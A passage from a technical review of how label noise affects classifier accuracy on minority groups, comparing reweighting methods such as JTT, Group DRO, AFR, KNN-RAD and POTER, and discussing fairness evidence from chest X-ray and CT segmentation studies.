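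| Minority fraction | Both groups follow one rule | Minority has its own rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.16 = 0.916 | 0.10 × 0.16 = 0.016 |
| 50% | 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.16 = 0.58 | 0.50 × 0.16 = 0.08 |

If both groups follow the same rule, raising the minority fraction replaces reliable labels with noisier ones and removes more than a third of the information about that rule, which lowers accuracy for both groups. If the minority has its own rule, majority examples provide no information about it, and the same increase in the minority fraction gives the classifier five times as much information about the minority's rule.

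Ordinary training does a little worse than the middle column indicates, because it gives every label equal weight. When the groups have similar inputs near the boundary, the effective information under ordinary training is the square of the average of $1-2\eta$, which is 0.88 for a 10% minority and 0.49 for a 50% minority.

Trusting all labels equally can make extra minority data harmful, even when no majority examples are removed. Suppose we add $k$ minority examples, with 30% of their labels flipped, to 90 clean majority examples. If both groups follow the same rule, ordinary training learns about as much as it would from $(90 + 0.4k)^2/(90+k)$ clean examples.

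| Noisy minority examples added | Equivalent number of clean examples |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 |
| 10 | 88.4 |
| 45 | 86.4 |
| 90 | 88.2 |
| 180 | 97.2 |

The number falls at first and returns to its starting value only after about 113 additions. This shallow dip occurs whenever the flip rate is above 25%, and giving the noisy labels less weight would remove it.

### Wrong labels and misleading backgrounds

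In Waterbirds, the same true rule applies to both groups. According to a theorem in *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024), label noise still makes a large model more likely to rely on the background rule. Like Sagawa and colleagues, Qiao and Low study linear models that can memorise every exception to a rule, and they assume that the core features classify all clean examples correctly.

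The main idea again comes from counting exceptions. The table assumes 1,000 training examples, of which 50 belong to the minority.

| Labels flipped | Exceptions to the background rule | Exceptions to the bird rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 10% of all labels | 140 | 100 | 40 |
| 40% of all labels | 410 | 400 | 10 |
| 40% of minority labels only | 30 | 20 | 10 |

The difference is the bird rule's advantage, and it equals $n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $\gamma$ is the majority's share. Qiao and Low prove that the spurious solution is likely to have the shorter weight vector when

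$$\|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 - \|w_{\text{spu}}\|^2 \;\ge\; n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)\,C$$

The left side measures how much larger the weights on the core features must be than those on the spurious features, and $C$ is the average penalty for memorising one example. Noise lowers the right side, so a smaller difference in the required weights is enough to make the model rely on the background instead of the core features.

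The theorem covers noise spread over all groups, but the last two rows of the table show that only the minority's noise affects the difference. A mislabelled majority example is an exception to both rules, so it cancels out. A mislabelled minority example, such as a waterbird on land labelled "landbird", fits the background rule and is an exception only to the bird rule. In the Waterbirds training set, flipping 60% of the 240 minority labels would leave 96 exceptions to the background rule and create 144 to the bird rule, so the background rule would need less memorising.

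Qiao and Low confirmed the direction of the effect in a simulation with 1,000 examples, a 99% majority and 3,000 irrelevant features. With clean labels, the model was almost perfect on the minority. As they added label noise to all groups, minority error rose much faster than majority error. Training on more data lowered both error rates.

They also flipped 10% of the labels in Waterbirds and CelebA and fine-tuned a pretrained 50-layer network. In the first two rows below, each group is a separate training environment. In the last two, each minority group is split unevenly between two mixed environments.

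| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, no added noise | With 10% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.7% | 61.4% |
| CelebA | 88.1% | 63.1% |
| Waterbirds, mixed environments | 81.5% | 64.6% |
| CelebA, mixed environments | 71.7% | 65.4% |

A drop of 25 points is large for 10% noise, but it's weak evidence for the proposed mechanism. In the first two rows, the training loss gives all four groups equal weight, which removes the overall correlation between background and label. This weighting also makes each of the 56 waterbirds on land count heavily, so five or six wrong labels among them could lower accuracy considerably even if the classifier doesn't rely on backgrounds.

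Qiao and Low suspect that the mechanism is weaker in real images than in their simulations. Pretrained networks need fewer training steps, so they have less time to memorise wrong labels. In CelebA, a person's sex may also be harder to recognise than blond hair, in which case the spurious rule isn't the easier one to learn.

### Noise in one group of a census dataset

Wang and colleagues studied noise in only one group's labels using Adult, a census dataset with income as the label. They flipped 30% of women's training labels at random, left men's labels unchanged and trained a logistic regression. On clean test labels, the model classified 91.6% of women and 80.4% of men correctly.

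The group with the noisy labels had the higher accuracy because about 89% of the women have the same true label, a figure that follows from the published error rates. A classifier that gave every woman that label would be about 89% accurate, so the 91.6% accuracy is not evidence that the noise was harmless.

Wang and colleagues ran the experiment mainly to test a fairness constraint, which required the classifier to find equal shares of the positive cases among men and women, as measured on the noisy labels. With this constraint, accuracy fell to 73.0% on men, although their labels were clean, and to 88.3% on women.

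To see why, suppose two identical groups have balanced classes, and a classifier marks a share $T$ of true positives and a share $F$ of true negatives as positive. If one group has clean labels, the classifier appears to find a share $T$ of its positives. If the other group's labels are flipped at rate $\eta$, it appears to find only $(1-\eta)T + \eta F$. These shares can be equal only if $T = F$, meaning the classifier's predictions are unrelated to the true label.

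Wang and colleagues also varied the flip rate for women, this time requiring the classifier to equalise both $T$ and $F$ across the sexes.

| Women's labels flipped | Accuracy, both sexes | Largest gap in error rates between the sexes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 0.5 points |
| 10% | 83.2% | 3.9 points |
| 20% | 82.1% | 3.8 points |
| 30% | 81.4% | 7.2 points |
| 40% | 79.6% | 5.1 points |

Overall accuracy fell slowly, which is plausible when labels are flipped at random in one group and the other group's labels are clean. The gap between the sexes grew much more, though it did not rise steadily with the noise.

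### Errors that depend on the class

Zhang and colleagues studied label noise that affects the classes within one group differently, as missed diagnoses do. They trained small networks on four tabular datasets and compared the results with those of networks trained on clean labels. They measured the AUC and the "sufficiency gap", which is how far, on average, each group's true rate is from the overall rate among people with the same predicted risk.

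| Dataset and groups | AUC, noisy labels | AUC, clean labels | Gap, noisy labels | Gap, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by race | 0.731 | 0.854 | 0.040 | 0.003 |
| Adult, by sex | 0.899 | 0.919 | 0.029 | 0.013 |
| Law students, by race | 0.581 | 0.838 | 0.108 | 0.018 |
| Crime, by ethnicity | 0.741 | 0.825 | 0.075 | 0.046 |

The gap arises because the same score represents different true risks in the two groups. If doctors miss 30% of cases in one group and the classifier fits each group's labels well, a predicted risk of 42% corresponds to a true risk of 60% in that group but 42% in the other.

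The damage varied widely between datasets. The classifier was not much better than guessing on the law student data, but its AUC fell by only 0.02 on Adult. Zhang and colleagues made the groups equal in size before adding noise, so the minority fraction doesn't explain these differences. The AUC covers both groups together, so it doesn't show how much of the loss fell on each group.

### Rare classes with wrong labels

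The effect of noise also depends on how many correctly labeled examples a group has left. *Robust Learning from Noisily Labeled Long-Tailed Data via Fairness Regularizer* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) varies the imbalance and the noise rate together, and its minorities are mostly rare classes. On CIFAR-10, the largest class has 5,000 images and the others get progressively smaller. A wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other nine classes. The last two columns follow from these class sizes.

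| Largest to smallest class | Accuracy, 20% noise | Accuracy, 50% noise | Correct share of "rarest class" labels, 20% noise | Same, 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 80.7% | 70.5% | 47% | 18% |
| 50 to 1 | 65.0% | 51.5% | 21% | 6% |
| 100 to 1 | 61.8% | 36.4% | 13% | 4% |

The accuracies were measured on a balanced test set after ordinary training. Raising the noise rate from 20% to 50% lowered accuracy by 10 points at the mildest imbalance and by 25 points at the strongest, so noise did more harm when the minority group was smaller.

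The shortage of correctly labelled images in the rarest class probably matters more than the number of mislabelled images added to it. At 100 to 1 imbalance and 50% noise, only 25 of the roughly 710 images with that class's label belong to it. Wei and colleagues also tested noise that mostly turns rare labels into common ones. This noise also leaves the class with 25 correctly labelled images, but by the same arithmetic they make up about 42% of the images with its label. Accuracy was 37.4%, almost the same as with the first kind of noise.

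In another experiment, they removed one small cluster of training images at a time and retrained the network. Accuracy on the test clusters changed more when 20% of the training labels were wrong than when all were correct. They conclude that small subgroups have more influence under label noise. However, networks trained on noisy labels may also vary more between runs. Retraining several times on the full noisy dataset would show how much of the change is due to this variation.

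### Adding noise to equalise the rates

If unequal noise rates shift the decision threshold, one remedy is to even them out by randomly flipping some of the cleaner labels. Liu and Wang propose this because random flips are easy to add, whereas wrong labels are hard to find and correct.

Suppose that 30% of positive examples and 10% of negative ones have the wrong label. By the earlier formula, the classifier then predicts "positive" only when the true probability of that class is above 67%. Changing a random one in six of the negative labels to positive corrects some positive examples and mislabels some negative ones, so both error rates become 25% and the threshold returns to 50%. The labels also become less informative, as the factor $1-\eta_+-\eta_-$ falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

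Their method finds the noisier class without any clean labels. It measures how often an example's two nearest neighbours both share its label. With the rates above and equal numbers of positive and negative labels, both neighbours would agree with an example labelled positive 46% of the time, and with one labelled negative 52% of the time. The method then flips more labels in the cleaner class until the two figures match.

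Liu and Wang tested it with a one-layer network on three datasets, including FairFace, a collection of face images. The table gives accuracy on clean test labels.

| Dataset | Wrong labels, negative and positive class | Before | After adding noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 0% and 20% | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| FairFace | 10% and 30% | 83.2% | 87.8% |
| FairFace | 20% and 40% | 78.3% | 81.9% |
| Adult | 10% and 20% | 72.3% | 71.9% |
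| Adult | 20% and 40% | 63.5% | 66.0% |

On FairFace the gains are clear. On Adult, results got slightly worse in one setting, contrary to the caption, and the gain in the last row is small compared with the standard deviation of 8 points between runs. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, balancing the noise rates raised accuracy by less than a point when the rates differed by 10 or 20 points. When they differed by 30 points, balancing lowered accuracy from 89.8% to 88.0%, because evening out such a large difference requires adding too much noise.

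If the flips in each group are random and go both ways, adding noise to equalise the groups only destroys information, because the threshold is already in the right place. In the example with a 10% minority and a shared rule, raising the majority's noise to the minority's 30% would cut the information from 0.916 to 0.16.

Equalising the label noise in two groups can help under a fairness constraint, because the groups' error rates measured on noisy labels then become comparable. Liu and Wang gave one group 20% noise and the other 40%. On FairFace, equalising the two lowered the measured unfairness of a logistic regression from 5.9 to 1.4 and slightly raised its accuracy. On COMPAS, the unfairness rose from 2.9 to 6.1.

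The neighbour check relies on every example having the same true class as its two nearest neighbours. This may often be false for minority examples with misleading backgrounds. The images most similar to a waterbird in a forest are probably landbirds in forests, so the waterbird's correct label would differ from theirs and the check would count it as noise.

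## Training methods that favour the minority, tested with wrong labels

To give minority examples more weight, a training method must first identify them. When the training data has no group labels, many methods select examples on which an ordinary network has a high loss. This works well when the labels are correct, because a network that relies on backgrounds misclassifies gulls in forests. But a landbird in a forest mislabelled as a waterbird also has a high loss, so these methods give extra weight to mislabelled examples too.

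### Two sources of high loss

If a network classifies the Waterbirds images by background alone, its prediction conflicts with the recorded label for every correctly labelled minority image and every mislabelled majority image.

| Labels flipped | Mislabelled majority images | Correctly labelled minority images | Minority share of the conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 240 | 100% |
| 10% of all labels | 456 | 216 | 32% |
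| 30% of all labels | 1,367 | 168 | 11% |
| 60% of minority labels only | 0 | 96 | 100% |

*Just Train Twice* (2021) describes JTT, a method that relies on such conflicts. It trains one network, then trains a second with extra weight on the training examples the first misclassified. If a share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong, the mislabelled majority images outweigh the correctly labelled ones once the extra weight exceeds a factor of $(1-\eta)/\eta$, which is 9 at a noise rate of 10% and 2.3 at 30%. Above that factor, the second network learns to give majority images the wrong label.

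Jo and colleagues compared JTT with five other methods when labels were flipped at random in every group. The table gives worst-group accuracy at each noise rate.

| Method | Gives more weight to | Waterbirds, 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | CelebA, 0% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | The group with the highest loss | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% | 89.3% | 54.8% |
| JTT | Misclassified examples | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% | 82.2% | 15.1% |
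| AFR | Poorly predicted examples | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% | 80.9% | 58.8% |
| KNN-RAD | Misclassified examples, after correcting labels | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% | 83.9% | 70.2% |
| END | Examples chosen by the network's uncertainty | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% | 82.6% | 77.8% |
| POTER | Examples similar to a clean reference set | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% | 90.4% | 78.2% |

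POTER is their own method. On Waterbirds it had the highest accuracy at every noise rate above zero, but on CelebA it was level with END at 30% noise. The figures for JTT and END come from an earlier paper, so small differences between those two and the other rows mean little.

### Group DRO and mislabelled groups

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. Sagawa and colleagues replace the average loss with the loss on the worst-off group:

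$$\min_\theta\; \max_g\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

At each step, Group DRO measures the loss on each group, increases the weight of groups with a high loss, and updates the network using the weighted losses. It also needs a strong penalty on large network weights or early stopping, because a network that fits every training example has almost no loss on any group. With standard settings on CelebA, Group DRO reached the same 41.1% worst-group accuracy as ERM. A stronger penalty raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 86.7%.

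Wrong labels change which images a group contains. With 30% of the labels flipped, about 1,090 Waterbirds images have a land background and the label "waterbird", but only 39 show a waterbird. A classifier that recognised every bird would appear to be wrong on 96% of this group, while random guessing would appear to be wrong on about 50% of every group. If Group DRO minimised the highest apparent error rate, it would therefore select random guessing over the perfect classifier. The classifier that minimises this rate labels about 51% of landbirds on land correctly, close to the 52.2% in the table.

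This calculation assumes that the groups follow the recorded labels. It also predicts 53% at a noise rate of 10%, well below the measured 72.9%. Jo and colleagues chose settings on clean validation data, which may have limited the loss of accuracy.

Giving the groups fixed, equal weights avoids the problem in principle. Among images with a land background, let $\alpha$ be the share of recorded landbirds that are really waterbirds, and $\beta$ the share of recorded waterbirds that are really landbirds. If the true error rates on the two kinds of bird are $e_1$ and $e_2$, the average of the two apparent error rates is

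$$\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2} + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,\frac{e_1+e_2}{2}$$

If $\alpha+\beta$ is below 1, the classifier with the lowest apparent average also has the lowest true average, but this does not always hold for the maximum.

Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, retrained the last layer of each network using fixed group weights and correct annotations of background or sex. With 30% of the class labels wrong, worst-group accuracy was still 84.8% on Waterbirds and 82.1% on CelebA. However, the networks had learned their features from clean labels, so the noise affected only the last layer.

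### AFR and the choice of emphasis

Automatic feature reweighting, or AFR, needs no group labels in the training data. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train an ordinary network on 80% of the training data and apply it to the other 20%. They record the probability $\hat p_i$ that the network gives to each example's label, then retrain the last layer on that 20% with the weights

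$$\mu_i \propto \beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}$$

The factor $\beta$ balances the classes, and $\gamma$ sets how much extra weight poorly predicted examples get. A penalty keeps the layer's parameters close to their original values. With clean labels on Waterbirds, $\gamma = 4.4$ gave each of the four groups between 15% and 31% of the total weight. With this $\gamma$, an example with $\hat p$ near 0 counts about 81 times as much as one with $\hat p$ near 1.

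If 30% of the labels are wrong and the network is confident about most images, weighting mislabelled majority images 2.3 times as heavily as correct ones is enough for them to outweigh the correct ones in total. This happens at a $\gamma$ of only about 0.85. No single $\gamma$ can then both balance the groups and stop the wrong labels from dominating. Tuning on clean validation data can select a low $\gamma$, which avoids a collapse like JTT's but leaves the minority with little weight. At $\gamma = 0$, AFR is ordinary training with balanced classes.

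Balancing the classes is sometimes enough to keep worst-group accuracy fairly stable when labels are wrong. On CivilComments, where toxic comments are rare for every identity group, AFR's worst-group accuracy fell only from 66.2% to 63.3% as the noise rate rose from zero to 30%. Jo and colleagues attribute the small drop to class balancing. POTER fell from 71.0% to 63.1% in the same test, so it had no advantage over AFR at 30% noise.

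### KNN-RAD and votes among neighbours

KNN-RAD corrects the labels before it looks for minority examples:

1. Run every training image through a network and find its $k$ nearest neighbours in the network's feature space.
2. Replace each image's label with the most common label among its neighbours.
3. Train a linear classifier with a very strong penalty, so that it relies on a few easy features, such as those for the background.
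4. Treat the images it misclassifies as the minority, and retrain the last layer with extra weight on them.

The last two steps are an earlier method, RAD, from Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*.

If an image has 15 neighbours of its own class and 30% of all labels are wrong, the neighbours' vote gives the wrong label only about 5% of the time. Stromberg and colleagues cite a bound on the error of such votes in which noise at rate $p$ contributes $p/\big((1-2p)\sqrt{k}\big)$, where $k$ is the number of neighbours. Noisier labels therefore require more neighbours, and the method assumes that $p$ is below one half.

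Their own tests gave much better results than those in the table above, with 86.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds at 30% noise instead of 68.9%. Jo and colleagues attribute the difference to the features, which in the original tests came from a network trained on clean labels. When the whole training process uses noisy labels, the neighbours become less reliable. The vote can also overrule the correct label of a waterbird in a forest, for the same reason that Liu and Wang's neighbour check can wrongly flag that label as noise.

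### POTER and the reference set

POTER computes its weights from a small set of images with known classes and groups, without using a network's errors. In the test with noise in the minority groups, this set contains only minority images from the validation data. In the test with random label flips in every group, it contains equal numbers of minority and majority images within each class.

Optimal transport is the cheapest way of moving one distribution onto another, much like moving piles of sand into a new shape. Here the piles are the training images, the new shape is the reference set, and the cost of a move is the squared distance between two images' features. Training images can only move onto reference images with the same class label. The calculation gives each training image a number $f_i$, which measures how the total cost would change if that image had more weight. POTER then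 sets

$$w_i \propto e^{-f_i/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. It gives both classes the same total weight, caps the largest weights, and trains the network once.

A landbird on land with the label "waterbird" can be matched only to reference waterbirds, whose features are far from its own, so it gets a low weight. An ordinary waterbird on water also gets a fairly low weight because the training set has too many similar images. With clean labels, the average weights that Jo and colleagues report raise the minority's share of the total weight from 5% to about 36%. Average accuracy was 92.7%, compared with 97.3% for ERM.

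Replacing $f_i$ with the distance to the nearest reference images lowered worst-group accuracy on clean Waterbirds from 90.9% to 76.7%. With this distance, thousands of training images in a crowded region can all get high weights because they are close to the same few reference images. Under optimal transport, they have to share those few images.

The features come from a network pretrained on other photographs, so wrong bird labels can't distort them.

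### Noise only in the minority

Jo and colleagues also flipped labels only in the minority groups, which for CelebA means blond men.

| Minority labels flipped | KNN-RAD, Waterbirds | POTER, Waterbirds | KNN-RAD, CelebA | POTER, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.1% | 90.0% | 79.4% | 90.6% |
| 20% | 77.5% | 89.0% | 76.9% | 88.0% |
| 30% | 72.6% | 86.4% | 73.3% | 87.6% |
| 40% | 52.9% | 84.8% | 70.4% | 87.2% |
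| 50% | 17.9% | 82.4% | 73.0% | 87.2% |
| 60% | 7.5% | 78.3% | 63.7% | 84.8% |

When the flip rate is above 50%, most of the minority's recorded labels are wrong. With two classes, flipping 60% of the minority's labels produces the same data as swapping its two classes and flipping 40%, so no method can tell the two cases apart from the training labels alone. The correctly labelled majority images don't help, because the bird and the background agree in them and a rule based on either one fits.

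Voting among neighbours increases the error rate when most of their labels are wrong. If 60% are wrong, a vote among 15 neighbours gives the wrong answer about 79% of the time. KNN-RAD's accuracy on Waterbirds had already fallen steeply at 40% noise, perhaps because some of the neighbours were majority images of the other class.

By the formula for random flips, labels with a 60% error rate contain as much information near the decision boundary as labels with a 40% error rate, since $(1-2\eta)^2$ is 0.04 for both. But one needs correct labels from elsewhere to know that the labels with a 60% error rate should be reversed. POTER has such correct labels in its reference set, though it uses them to reduce the weight of doubtful images instead of reversing their labels. At this error rate, only 96 correctly labelled minority images remain in the Waterbirds training set, compared with 555 of blond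 men in CelebA. This may be why accuracy fell further on Waterbirds.

The test included only KNN-RAD and POTER. JTT and AFR would also be worth testing. A network that relies on backgrounds would have a low loss on mislabelled minority images, so these methods might ignore the wrong labels that KNN-RAD spreads.

### A smaller or noisier reference set

The standard reference set for Waterbirds has 599 images, 466 of landbirds on water and 133 of waterbirds on land. That is about two and a half times as many minority images as the training set contains. Jo and colleagues tested how far POTER depends on it:

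| Reference set | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 599 images | 90.9% |
| 25% of the images | 91.1% |
| 10% of the images, about 60 | 89.8% |
| 10% of class labels flipped | 87.9% |
| 20% of class labels flipped | 85.7% |
| 30% of class labels flipped | 82.5% |
| Whole validation set, no group labels | 89.3% |

Sixty images were almost enough to compute the weights, but the other settings stayed the same, so the full validation set of 1,199 images with group labels still helped choose the final model. With 30% of the reference labels flipped, about 60% of the reference "waterbirds" were really landbirds, yet accuracy fell by only eight points.

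All these tests used the original training labels, so none combined a noisy training set with a small or noisy reference set. That combination matters because a reference set with wrong labels can't reliably reveal wrong labels in the training set.

The result without group labels probably depends on the even split of backgrounds in Waterbirds' validation set. In CelebA's validation set, only 182 of the 3,056 blond people are men, so a reference set drawn from them without group labels would be mostly women. POTER also does not yet handle groups missing from the validation data.

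### Weights from influence functions

Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, also use clean data to weight the training examples, but they measure each example's effect on the classifier directly. Their method, GSR, sets aside 10% of the training data and trains a network on the rest. It then retrains only the last layer on the held-out images and estimates how giving image $i$ more weight would change the loss on each group $g$ in a clean target set:

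$$I_{i,g} = -\nabla L_g^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

Here $\nabla \ell_i$ and $\nabla L_g$ are the gradients of the loss on image $i$ and on the target group with respect to the last layer's weights, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A negative value means giving the image more weight in training would lower the group's loss. GSR raises the weights of images that would lower the loss of the groups where it is highest, retrains the layer, and repeats this 50 to 100 times.

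Influence can distinguish a useful high-loss image from a mislabelled one. For two classes, $\nabla \ell_i$ is $(p_i - y_i)\,x_i$, where $x_i$ is the image's feature vector, $y_i$ is its label (0 or 1), and $p_i$ is the predicted probability of class 1. Changing the label from 1 to 0 changes the first factor from $p_i - 1$, which is negative, to $p_i$, which is positive. A flipped label therefore reverses the sign of the influence, so an image that would have helped a group now harms it and gets less weight.

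Qiao and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the held-out labels, and worst-group accuracy fell only slightly. On Waterbirds, almost all the mislabelled minority images received weights close to zero. But only about 24 of the 479 held-out images should belong to the minority, so this finding is based on roughly ten images. The network had also learned its features from the other 90% of the training data, whose labels were clean. This is a much easier test than the one Jo and colleagues ran, and the results aren't directly comparable.

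### Wrong group annotations

Group labels can be wrong even when the class labels are right. For example, an annotator may record a muddy shore as water. Stromberg and colleagues studied this by flipping the background or sex annotation at random with probability $p$. Under simplifying assumptions, including unlimited data, they prove that reweighting and subsampling have the same worst-group accuracy. This accuracy falls steadily as $p$ rises and matches that of ordinary training when half the annotations are wrong.

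The fall is steep at first because the majority is so large. Suppose two minority groups make up 4% of the data and 5% of the annotations are wrong. The wrongly annotated majority examples then amount to 4.8% of the data, more than the entire minority. The second column below applies their formula to this example. The other columns give worst-group accuracy on CelebA after retraining the last layer.

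| Wrong annotations | True minority share after subsampling | CelebA, subsampling | CelebA, reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| 5% | 22% | 84.1% | 82.6% |
| 10% | 14% | 83.0% | 82.4% |
| 20% | 8% | 78.8% | 78.7% |

Even with 20% of the annotations wrong, both methods did far better than ordinary retraining, which reached 44.3%. RAD ignores the annotations, so it stayed at 83.5% however many were wrong. Stromberg and colleagues conclude that RAD does better on CelebA with only 5% of annotations wrong, but subsampling was still slightly ahead at that level.

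On Waterbirds, wrong annotations made no clear difference. The researchers retrained the last layer on validation images, where the backgrounds are already balanced, so random mistakes leave the group shares unchanged.

A wrong group annotation is a milder problem than a wrong class label, because the example's class label is still correct and only its weight is wrong. RAD does not use group annotations, but it relies on class labels to find the minority. With 20% of the class labels flipped, its worst-group accuracy was 50.7% on Waterbirds and 0% on CelebA.

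### Clean labels and fair comparisons

Every method here uses some clean validation data with group labels, but not in the same way.

| Method | Group labels for training data | Use of clean validation data | Assumption about the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | All examples | Choosing settings | Recorded labels and groups are correct |
| JTT and AFR | None | Choosing settings | Most high-loss examples have correct labels |
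| KNN-RAD | None | Choosing settings | Most neighbours have correct labels |
| POTER | None | Computing weights and choosing settings | Reference images represent the minority |
| GSR | None | Half for weights, half for settings | Labels in the target set are correct |

POTER and GSR therefore benefit much more from the same clean images than AFR or KNN-RAD. Qiao and colleagues recommend spending a limited annotation budget on the quality of the target set, which seems sensible because a few hundred labels cost much less than checking a whole training set.

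A simpler method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), trains on those labels directly by retraining the last layer on validation images, with equal numbers from each group. With clean training labels, Qiao and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy as 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, compared with 92.9% and 87.0% for GSR. Wrong training labels could harm DFR only through the features that the earlier layers learn. Jo and colleagues didn't include this version of DFR in their noise tests, so it's unclear how much of POTER's advantage comes from optimal transport and how much from having 599 correctly labelled minority images.

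## Evidence from medical imaging and face recognition

In hospitals and police work, the groups in a dataset are groups of people, and a wrong prediction can mean a missed disease or a false accusation. Experiments on X-rays, scans and faces mostly agree with the benchmarks that accuracy on a group improves when it makes up a larger share of the training data. But some results clearly show the opposite, and some gaps between groups persisted at every training mix the researchers tried.

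### The share of women in chest X-rays

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained a 121-layer network to detect 14 diseases in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They varied the share of women from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points while keeping the total number of images fixed. Men and women had equal numbers of images for each disease. They repeated this on 20 random splits of the data and measured the AUC for each sex.

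Networks trained on one sex did worse on the other. When a sex made up 25% of the training set, its average AUC was significantly lower than with a balanced set. Raising its share from 50% to 100% made no significant difference. Two other network designs and a second dataset, CheXpert, showed the same tendency.

The levelling off suggests that images of one sex can partly substitute for images of the other. If only a group's own images affected its accuracy, the power law of Rolf and colleagues with an exponent of 0.5 would predict that raising its share from 50% to 100% gives about 70% of the gain achieved between 25% and 50%. Larrazabal and colleagues conclude that diversity itself helps. Their significance tests are less informative about the size of the effect, and the 20 splits are not independent experiments because they reuse the same patients.

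Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, studied the same two collections. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* cites their work as a case where performance on women stayed constant, or sometimes fell, as women's share rose. They conclude, more mildly, that the training mix affects performance on each sex, strongly for some diseases, but doesn't fully explain the gap between the sexes. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in the NIH data, men had the higher AUC even when every training image showed a woman. In CheXpert, women had the higher AUC for the same disease.

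These findings are compatible with the 2020 results. Suppose that adding women to the training set raises their AUC from 0.75 to 0.80, while men stay at 0.85. The share of women then matters, but the gap remains. The two experiments also differ in design:

| | 2020 experiment | 2023 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of women | 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% | 0, 50 and 100% |
| Images per patient | All available | One |
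| Disease frequency | Same for both sexes | Could differ between the sexes |
| Network | One for all 14 diseases | A separate one for each disease |
| Random splits | 20 | 10 |

The third row matters because changing the share of women in the 2023 experiment could also change the number of diseased examples, much as adding men to CelebA reduces the number of blond examples.

### Repeat images, wrong labels and chest drains

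Some patients in the NIH collection have many X-rays, up to 184. Ordinary training counts a patient once per image, although all of that patient's images show the same rib cage. In a test set, one patient with that many images can noticeably shift the AUC for a whole sex. Using one image per patient removes this problem but shrinks the collection from 112,120 images to about 30,850.

Label errors are another possible explanation. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports and could misread "no change from previous" as "no finding". Weng and colleagues therefore chose an image labelled as diseased for each patient who had one. This gave a considerably higher AUC than choosing images at random, especially on the NIH data. They interpret this as evidence that many "no finding" labels are wrong.

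The improvement could have another cause. Under their rule, every healthy example comes from a patient with no recorded case of the disease, whereas random selection also includes patients whose lungs have recovered but still show traces of illness or treatment. These patients are harder to classify, so excluding them could raise the AUC even if all the labels were correct.

Wrong test labels can create a gap between groups without any difference in the classifier's performance. Let $a$ be the share of recorded positives that are really negative, and $b$ the share of recorded negatives that are really positive. If the errors are random within each true class, then

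$$\text{AUC}_{\text{measured}} - \tfrac12 = (1-a-b)\left(\text{AUC}_{\text{true}} - \tfrac12\right)$$

A trade-press report, AuntMinnieEurope's *Fairness-aware training improves pneumonia AI performance across sexes*, gives baseline AUCs of 0.882 for men and 0.837 for women. If the true AUC were 0.882 for both sexes and the men's labels were perfect, an $a+b$ of only about 12% among women would produce the whole gap. The AUCs alone can't show whether this happened. Balanced sampling combined with another debiasing method reduced some of the differences but raised sensitivity (the share of cases found) more in men than in women.

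Weng and colleagues also trained networks to detect pneumothorax on equal numbers of men and women, then tested them across collections. Large gaps appeared only on NIH test images, whichever collection the networks were trained on, which suggests that the NIH test set is a major source of the gap. To check whether breast tissue was obscuring the lungs, they cropped out the lower two fifths of every image, but the gap remained.

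Chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax, may explain a difference in accuracy between men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that classifiers were more likely to miss a pneumothorax in patients without a drain, in both NIH and CheXpert images. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of cases with a drain and 60% of those without, regardless of sex. If 60% of the men's cases and 40% of the women's have drains, it detects 78% of cases in men and 72% in women. Adding more women with the same mix of drains to the training set would not remove this difference.

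### Kidneys and skin lesions

Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024) report a clearer reversal in *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*. They studied segmentation, in which a network outlines an organ on a CT scan. Using two datasets, TotalSegmentator and AMOS, they trained some networks only on men's scans and others only on the same number of women's scans.

They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true organ divided by the sum of their volumes. The table shows how the score changed when the network was trained on the opposite sex instead of the patient's own.

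| Organ | Women, TotalSegmentator | Women, AMOS | Men, TotalSegmentator | Men, AMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right kidney | +3.6% | +0.3% | −5.9% | −0.1% |
| Left kidney | +2.5% | +1.3% | −6.2% | −0.4% |
| Liver | +1.6% | −2.6% | −0.7% | −0.2% |
| Pancreas | +4.2% | +1.4% | −2.8% | −1.6% |

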